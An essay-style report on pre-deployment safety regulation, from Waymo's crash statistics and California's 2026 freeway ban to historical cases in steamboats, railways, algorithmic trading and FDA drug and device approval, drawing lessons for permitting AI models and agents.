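Waymo has the best published record of any driverless car company. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Luck can't explain a difference that large over so many miles. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

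The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. Waymo has to report almost any contact its cars make, but people often don't call the police after a minor crash, even when somebody is hurt. Waymo therefore raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes. This is reasonable, because the unadjusted rate would make human drivers look safer than they are, but the size of the correction is an estimate. If the correction assumed that a third of injury crashes go unreported and in fact none did, the 82% would fall to 73%.

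Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and the average for human drivers includes drunk ones. If Britain's careful and competent driver has half as many injury crashes as average, the 82% reduction becomes 64% when Waymo is compared with that driver. Location also affects the comparison, because a mile in central San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb. Waymo accounts for much of this by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities.

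Insurance claims provide a different check, because they depend on who was to blame. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent car models. Waymo took part in this study too, but the error in any of these results would have to be very large for its cars to be worse than the average driver.

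The record is much less informative about deaths. Human drivers at the old national rate would have killed about three people in 270 million miles, and the difference between three deaths and one could easily be chance. A fatal crash can also involve a driverless car that didn't cause it. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and somebody died.

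### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Service began to return in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

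On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from all California freeways starting November 11. Waymo pointed out in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything on Route 101.

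The incidents on Route 101 would therefore not have counted against Waymo's 82%. An injury rate counts only injuries that have already happened, and three cars among road workers are a good reason to act before the rate changes. The ban is also consistent with the record, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than people on city streets and still be bad at recognising a closed lane at 65 miles an hour. An average over 270 million miles, mostly on streets, is weak evidence of how safe they are on freeways.

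In July, Waymo itself judged that its repair was good enough. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the DMV's view that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. This time Waymo has to convince the DMV. Potter writes that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it has set no date for a decision.

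The ban is a rare example of a company going back a stage. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, so its freeway service has returned to roughly the first step in the table, while its city service continues. The 2026 rules encourage this kind of narrow restriction. The company can ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Cruise, by contrast, lost its whole driverless service in 2023. A narrow penalty should be easier for an official to impose, because a mistaken one does the company less harm.

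### What the permits can take credit for

Waymo's good record doesn't show that California's permits work, because the company runs much the same software in Phoenix and Austin under lighter rules. Its careful expansion may have more to do with its owners' patience and fear of a ruinous crash than with California's permit requirements.

The worst early accident, in Arizona, is weaker evidence for permits than it looks, because Uber could legally have tested the same car in California. In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit. California's DMV cancelled the registration of its 16 cars, and Uber took them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had a safety driver, and Uber had obtained a California permit for that kind of testing a year earlier. About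 50 companies had one by the time of the crash.

The evidence is better that a permit helps after something goes wrong. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses. It asked Waymo to keep off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo declined and kept operating while it changed its software and issued a federal recall. The district had no permit to withdraw, and Texas law barred the city from requiring one. California, by contrast, could ban Waymo from its freeways within a week of the incident on Route 101.

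Comparing Waymo's crash rates in the two kinds of state is unlikely to show whether the permits make its cars safer. Suppose Waymo has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the permits prevent a fifth of them. Telling the two rates apart with 95% confidence would take around 250 million miles under each set of rules, or nearly twice Waymo's whole record in total. California's decisions also affect other states. After the November ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, though no regulator there had told it to. If California's rules make cars safer in Arizona, the two states will have similar crash rates, and the permits will appear to have no effect.

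We would learn more by comparing companies. Tesla has sold rides in Austin since June 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, but in October 2026 it held only California's permit to test with a driver. If companies with only that permit crash more often in Texas than companies with California deployment permits, then the deployment permits at least go to the safer companies. The permit process may not have made those companies safer, though, because they may have been safer before they applied.

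To find out whether permits improve the cars, the DMV could publish what it makes applicants fix. Its rules already provide for a notice of correction when an application is deficient. Most notices may concern missing paperwork, but if a company repaired a dangerous fault only because of one, that repair would be a direct benefit of requiring permission first. Driverless trucks offer another test. Carrier Atlas reports that many Californian companies had to test their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas, because California had no route to approval before April 2026. Companies that now apply in California must write a safety case while their trucks are already running in Texas, so researchers could check whether those trucks have fewer crashes and near misses after the safety case is written.

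Freeway driving may provide an answer sooner. If Waymo resumes it in Phoenix before California's DMV lets it do so there, the number of closed work zones its cars enter on Phoenix freeways will give some idea of how much the DMV's extra caution helped.

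## Boilers, railways and automated trading: what safety standards did for earlier machines

Safety rules for steamboats and railways have a much longer record than permits for driverless cars. In both industries, deaths fell after Congress imposed a pre-deployment standard, a safety requirement that a machine must meet before use. But both industries were already getting safer before the laws took effect, so the fall in deaths is weak evidence that the laws worked.

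### Steamboats under a weak law and a strong one

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries often blew up. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis. Congress did not regulate boilers in response, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study why they exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded.

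The first federal safety law came in 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. Judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers every six months. An owner who failed to deliver an inspection certificate would lose the boat's licence and owe $500, according to Federal Cases' *Case No. 15,458*. But the law never defined a safe boiler. The owner paid the inspector $5 for each visit, which was the inspector's only income from the work, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

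The 1838 act also relied on lawsuits. It made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Victims brought few cases, partly because many owners had no assets that a court could seize to pay damages.

In 1852 Congress replaced this system for most passenger boats. The government now paid the inspectors, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the new system, as Stein (1992) describes in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. The law capped a boiler's working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, and once a year an inspector tested each boiler by pumping in water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack in this test without much danger, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. Boats also needed safety valves, one in a locked case to stop the crew tampering with it, and engineers and pilots needed licences.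 Congress barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until the steamer complied.

The historian John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" presented these laws as the remedy for an unregulated system that had failed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) tested that view with new figures for explosions and traffic on the western rivers. The totals in the table are the 1994 paper's accident rates multiplied by its traffic estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

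| Period | Person-miles | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before either law | 3.0 billion | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 act | 16.9 billion | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 act | 20.8 billion | 47 | 578 | 28 |

Deaths rose from about 92 to 111 a year after the 1838 act, because traffic grew faster than safety improved. They fell to 72 a year after the 1852 act, although annual traffic had more than doubled again.

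Deaths per mile fell 62% after the useless law and 70% after the strong one, so the two look almost equally effective by this measure. This is partly because Congress acted after a terrible year. The Moselle alone caused more than half of the deaths in 1838, and the following years would probably have been better even without a law. Boats were also improving steadily as mechanics made better parts and owners learned from accidents.

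To separate the laws from this trend, Langlois and colleagues estimated an equation of the form

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × ln(age of fleet) + d × ln(people per boat) + k × (1 after 1852, otherwise 0)

The number k measures how far the explosion rate after 1852 fell below the rate the other terms predict. The estimate was −1.05, so the actual rate was e^(−1.05), or 35%, of the predicted rate. A similar term for the 1838 act was never statistically significant.

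They also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward to 1860. At the traffic of those years, the projection implies about 131 explosions, but 47 happened. At roughly ten deaths per explosion, the difference is more than 800 lives. The explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, so part of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway.

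This is fairly good evidence, but it has no comparison group. Several safety devices were spreading just before 1852, including a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped. Older pumps stopped with the engine, so the water could run low at or near docks, where most explosions happened. If the new devices caused the drop, it should probably have begun a little earlier. Langlois and colleagues tested this by moving the supposed start of the law to 1848 and to 1850, and found no significant drop at either date.

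Langlois and colleagues did not compare the boats the 1852 act covered with those it exempted, which would have been a better test of its effect. According to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, the act exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats and steamers under 150 tons. If explosions became less common on larger passenger boats but not on these, the law would be a much more likely cause of the decline.

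They suggest that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than the regulations did. Their equation doesn't test this, and the first printing of the Franklin Institute's report was only 500 copies. Few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with 10,000 copies. The research probably helped most by giving Congress a better idea of what to require.

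### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the late nineteenth century, American railway workers usually joined freight cars by standing between them and fitting a pin through a metal link. Others rode on top of moving cars to work the brakes by hand. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993).

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic, and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train without hand brakes. No official had to approve a train before it ran. Railways faced a $100 fine for each violation and could no longer argue in court that a worker injured by an unlawful car had accepted the risk. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended the original deadline from January 1898 to August 1900. Lawyers,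 Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) attributes the delay to the railways' financial difficulties after the Panic of 1893.

Coupling accidents injured 49 of every 1,000 trainmen in 1893 and 11 of every 1,000 in 1908. McDonald calls the laws' effect rapid and dramatic, but these are only before-and-after figures, and 1893 is a poor starting point. Coupling deaths fell from 310 to 181 in the next year, years before the compliance deadline. A depression had begun, and the railways employed 11% fewer trainmen, who may also have had fewer cars to couple.

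The injury figures around the deadline are more persuasive. The rate stayed between 28 and 31 per 1,000 from 1897 to 1899, then fell to 20 in 1900 and 11 in 1901, as one would expect if many railways put off the work until the deadline. The death rate is less convincing evidence, because it fell from 1.01 per 1,000 in 1899 to 0.63 in 1902 but was back at 1.06 in 1904. Better reporting may explain some of that rise, though companies would have found it harder to leave out a death than an injury such as a crushed finger.

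British railways, which the American law did not cover, provide a rough comparison group. The table shows annual deaths per 1,000 trainmen, taken from Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| United States, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
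| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Coupling deaths fell by 0.95 per 1,000 in the United States and by 0.20 in Britain. If the American rate had improved only as much as the British one, about 157 more American trainmen would have died in coupling accidents in 1901. That figure overstates the law's effect, because more than half of the American improvement came by 1895. Counting only the improvement after 1895 reduces the estimate to about 69 lives. The comparison is crude, since British railways carried less freight and started from a much lower death rate, but it suggests that the equipment saved lives.

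It did much less for trainmen's overall safety, since couplers don't protect anyone when trains collide. Trainmen's death rate from all causes fell by only 14% between 1889 and 1901, while the British rate fell by 48%.

Railways were also buying automatic couplers and air brakes before Congress required them to. Aldrich writes that they began after 1888, because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. By 1891, between 75% and 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars already had air brakes, according to Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization*. Not every life the equipment saved can therefore be credited to the law.

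Couplers needed a common rule more than most devices did, because freight cars passed from one railway to another. An automatic coupler was of little use if the next car had a link and pin or an automatic coupler that didn't fit. A railway that changed its cars early would pay the full cost but not get the full benefit until its competitors changed theirs. State laws made the problem worse by setting conflicting requirements. Even railways that wanted the equipment had a reason to wait, which a single national deadline removed.

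After 1900 Congress passed many more rules for locomotives and freight cars. Aldrich thinks their combined effect was small because they dealt with minor risks. He gives more weight to a 1908 law that made it easier for railway workers to win damages. The cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and the death rate among railway employees declined steadily after 1910. Once railways had installed the obvious safety equipment, the remaining dangers varied from yard to yard, and the companies knew more about them than Congress did.

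### Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865

Britain wrote the Locomotive Act of 1865 for heavy steam engines that moved farm machinery along country roads. Some engines were eight feet wide, and people feared they would frighten horses, block lanes and damage road surfaces. The Act limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

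Nobody seems to have measured how this affected accidents. An engine at walking pace probably hurt fewer people than the same engine at ten miles an hour, the limit until 1865, but there are no reliable before-and-after figures and no comparison group.

The harm to motor cars is easier to see, though no easier to measure. When light petrol cars arrived from France and Germany in the 1890s, they counted as locomotives. In October 1895 the engineer John Henry Knight drove one through Farnham, and the authorities prosecuted him for having neither a licence nor a man walking in front. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* points out that Parliament had dropped the requirement for the man to carry a flag in 1878, but cars still had to keep to his walking pace, so a 20-mile journey took at least five hours.

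In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old law and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. British car-making grew quickly afterwards, which suggests that the law had held it back. How much is uncertain, because French and German engineers also had a head start in building cars.

The act's worst feature was that it gave makers no way to win an exemption by showing that a vehicle was safe. A light car with excellent brakes had to obey the same limit as a 14-ton traction engine, and its maker's only recourse was to lobby Parliament. A law that defines dangerous AI models by the computation used to train them could have a similar flaw, unless officials can exempt a model that turns out to be harmless.

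### Software that trades faster than people can watch it

A steamboat engineer had some chance of noticing low water before the boiler burst. Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read a warning. The damage from a fault is roughly

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop it)

Better staff can shorten the minutes, but they can't react in a fraction of a second. Only an automatic limit can do that.

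The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, required such limits in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers needed automatic checks to block orders that looked mistaken or would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. They had to review these controls regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. No official had to test the controls before the broker could trade. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, and the rest that November.

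Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The program split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the program.

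In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders arrived with that marker on August 1, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth started the old program, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

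Knight received 212 customer orders and made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, losing about $10 million a minute.

Knight had installed the software a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. This gave no protection, because the New York Stock Exchange programme that used the marker did not begin until August 1. The earlier days could not reveal the fault because the software had not yet received the orders that would set it off.

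Between 8:01 that morning and the opening of the market at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error in the old program. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which started the old program on those servers as well.

A hard limit could have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit.

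The rule already required a working limit. In 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm met the rule. They had not considered what would happen if the order-routing software itself failed. An outside inspector might also have missed the forgotten program, but could have sent a large number of simulated orders through the system to see whether anything stopped them.

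The case is also awkward for supporters of liability. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to SEC (2013), far less than the $460 million it had already lost on the trades. It had a strong financial reason to install the limit but didn't, because nobody there had recognised the danger.

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the rule's checks slowed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on extreme speed. Other traders could then update their prices in time, and trading became cheaper. This is evidence that a safety check need not make a market work worse, but it does not show that the check prevents accidents.

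European rules go further on testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set out how it will develop and test a trading algorithm before using or substantially updating it. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The same rules apply in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms in *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate automatic checks on orders, and firms typically introduced algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. The FCA worked largely from the firms' own assessments and documents, followed by data requests and meetings, so its review is better evidence of which controls firms have installed than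 of how well those controls would work in an emergency.

A real error tested such controls on May 2, 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, according to the FCA. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, about 0.3% of the erroneous order. The algorithm helped to limit the damage because its designers had made it spread sales over the day. The FCA still fined Citigroup £27.8 million, which was reasonable given how much of the order its controls had let through.

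Neither case gives an accident rate, so we can't tell whether runaway trading has become less common under the newer rules. Supervisors have also applied those rules unevenly. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance because national practice had diverged on matters including pre-trade controls and testing. The guidance also covers the use of AI in trading (ESMA, 2026).

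### The conditions under which standards worked

The 1852 steamboat act addressed a measurable hazard with known remedies, and it barred owners from carrying passengers on boats that failed inspection. Inspectors could measure a boiler's pressure and use a water test to check whether the boiler could withstand it. Some boats already used the remedies. The 1838 act also threatened owners with the loss of a licence, but the threat was weak because inspectors had no standard to apply and depended on the $5 that the owner paid them.

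Railway safety standards worked without advance approval, probably because anyone standing beside a freight car could see whether it had the right coupler. The power to refuse approval matters most when a defect is hidden, as in a boiler plate or a trading program. The danger at Knight Capital was easy to measure in dollars and cheap to remedy, but only the firm's own employees checked the program.

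The home insurer's claims agent could meet all three conditions. Reviewers can count wrongful refusals, and engineers know how to build a payment limit. An inspector could copy the boiler test. If the agent may pay out no more than $1 million a day, the inspector could submit $1.5 million of fictitious claims in a test system to check that payments stop at the limit, and withhold the insurer's permit until they do.

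Frontier models are closer to the boilers of 1830. Nobody can yet measure the chance that one will cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows a remedy as dependable as a thicker boiler plate. Paying for research was sensible in 1830 and would be sensible now. But Congress could have set some requirements before anyone had a complete theory. Engineers already knew that explosions tended to follow low water, even though they misunderstood why. An 1832 bill would have banned boats from building up steam at a dock without enough water in the boiler, and would have provided federally funded inspections. Congress did not pass it, and almost 2,300 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1831 and 1852.

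## Medicines and medical devices: the measured costs and benefits of approval before sale

Since 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to keep a new drug off the American market until its maker shows that it is safe. This is the longest-running test of making permission depend on demonstrated safety, and probably the best measured. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared FDA drug approval to a possible rule that advanced AI systems be "proven safe" before release. Castro reports the remark in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* and calls the comparison misplaced.

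Both sides of the AI debate cite the FDA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* cites the agency's caution to argue against approval for AI. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, credits the FDA with turning a trade in snake oil into a market for rigorously tested drugs. There is evidence for both views. Approval made new drugs much more expensive to develop, but devices that went through stricter review seem to have had fewer safety problems.

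### What Congress changed in 1962

Under the 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, so the existing safety rule had largely worked in the United States, but the disaster helped a stricter law pass.

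The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over trials, so companies had to submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people.

Those trials now come in phases. Phase I tests for toxic effects, usually in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and benefit in patients, and the largest trials usually assign people at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. Because the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their health is probably due to the drug. The FDA then reviews the whole file and can require further studies after approval.

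Proving that a drug works is more like showing commercial readiness than showing safety. Before 1962, American doctors and patients judged for themselves whether a drug was worth using, much as the home insurer now judges whether an agent is worth buying. Studies of the 1962 law therefore measure the effects of adding an official test of usefulness and more control over trials, not the effects of the safety test, which already existed.

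### The missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. American companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound had not been on the market before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and projected that pattern past 1962. The actual number fell far below the projection, and Peltzman attributed the entire drop to the amendments.

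The law might still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman checked this using the judgments of hospitals and other expert groups, and found that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his estimate of the net cost as $300 million to $400 million a year, in sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented.

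Peltzman's method attributes the effects of everything else that changed around 1962 to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several rival explanations. Chemists may have found the easiest drugs in the 1950s, and better methods of detecting side effects had made testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

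Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of having fewer easy discoveries left. He estimated that regulation had raised the research cost of a new drug by a factor of 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the second effect disappeared and the estimated effect of regulation rose to a factor of more than nine, too large a change for the estimate to be reliable.

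Grabowski and colleagues instead used Britain as a comparison. British companies had the same scientific knowledge as American ones and the same fear of another thalidomide. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

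| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

By 1966–70, output per dollar had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and a third in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, they roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Grabowski and colleagues' more careful estimates are that the amendments multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of its total rise.

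So Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law for the whole decline, but right that it had a large effect. Britain's later experience supports this. After Britain began to require proof that drugs worked, its output per dollar fell by 58%, compared with 26% in the United States over the same years. The comparison's main weakness is that the British figures include only two years before 1962.

Neither study can measure how many dangerous drugs companies abandoned because they expected the FDA to refuse them. Peltzman thought that losses from unsafe or useless drugs were trivial compared with the gains from innovation. That may be right for medicines, where doctors can stop prescribing a drug once they notice the harm, but it is a poor guide to a frontier model whose weights anyone can copy, because the copies can stay in use after the harm is noticed.

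Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Mulligan also argues that any account of the FDA's costs is incomplete if it ignores patients who, while they wait, turn to unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments outside the agency's control. Similarly, if an authority takes a year to approve a well-tested AI claims agent, some insurance staff may paste customers' files into whatever model they can download.

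### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by set deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared the later safety records of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those of other new drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. Of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline, 14% had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

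The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the agency had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but with so few drugs in each group, reclassifying a few would change its size considerably.

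*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern over a longer period. Approvals clustered just before deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that these problems arose because hurried staff cut short the last steps, such as deciding what warnings doctors need.

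Reviews of difficult drugs may also be more likely to run until the deadline, in which case the drugs rather than rushed reviewing would explain some of the problems. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but they could match them only on what the records contained. The result is still a reason to be wary of AI bills that give evaluators a fixed number of days. An evaluator who finds something odd in a model just before the deadline should be able to pause the countdown.

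### Devices that reached Europe first

European and American rules for medical devices allow a more direct comparison between light and strict approval. In the European Union in the 2000s, private certification firms approved high-risk devices mainly on evidence that a device was safe and performed as its maker intended. The FDA more often wanted a clinical trial to show that patients benefited.

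*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and joint, and nervous-system devices that won European approval between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) had been subject to a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for differences such as device type and company size, the estimated rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

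The Europe-first group includes 103 devices that had no American approval. Some of their makers may have taken riskier products to Europe because approval there was easier. If so, the study doesn't show that an American review would have made the same device safer, but it would still show some benefit of strict approval, since those products never reached American patients.

American patients also had to wait for 129 devices that eventually reached both markets, and the study did not measure how the delay affected them. European patients may have benefited less from earlier approval than the dates suggest. One of the researchers told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European clinicians seemed to be waiting to recommend a device until they had results from the American trials, which the FDA had made companies run.

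Many medical devices turn out to have faults even after strict approval. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had been recalled, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Most of these devices were implants, so the rate is not a good estimate for software.

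### AI devices approved because they resemble older ones

Most AI devices have never faced that demanding review. Under the FDA's usual route for devices, 510(k), a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, most of them for radiology. The agency had cleared 877 of the 903 (97.1%) through 510(k).

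The companies reported a clinical study for 505 devices, said there was none for 218 and left the matter unclear for 180. Many of the studies tested the software on old patient records, and only 12 were randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard. Among devices authorised by December 2025, it could link only 34 to registered trials, and only three to trials of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. It probably missed some trials because it found them through links in the FDA's summaries. A trial of death rates would be excessive for a program that just measures a scan faster.

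When products change often, approving each new version because it resembles the last can let small losses in performance add up. Suppose reviewers accept a new cancer detector if it misses at most two more cancers per 100 than the previous one. After five generations, a detector could miss 15 in 100 where the original missed five, even though every comparison looked acceptable. Windecker and colleagues point out that a company may even use a recalled device as its comparison. An authority that approved new versions of an AI agent this way would run the same risk, so it should keep comparing them with a fixed standard.

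Devices without a reported clinical study have had more recalls. The figures below come from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same 903 products.

| Clinical study reported? | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

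The threefold difference shrinks when the comparison accounts for other device features. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. For a typical device, Ren and colleagues' model gives a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the difference between them.

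Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link. In their sample of 950 devices, those without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for medical specialty, year and type of company, but not for hardware, which may explain part of the difference from Ren's result. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. These early recalls are consistent with companies discovering faults that a trial could have found, but they could also reflect the greater attention that new products get.

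Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems, such as people not using the software as its maker expected, for 31 products, 12 of which were recalled. This may be the most useful finding for AI agents, because an agent that people can use for almost anything will give them many more opportunities to use it in ways its maker didn't expect.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with an official's power to refuse approval. They argue that it depends on conditions that the drug industry largely meets and frontier AI largely doesn't.

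The 10,000th patient to take a drug gets the same substance as the first, so every patient's experience adds to what doctors know about it. An agent, by contrast, changes whenever its developer retrains the model or a customer connects it to new tools.

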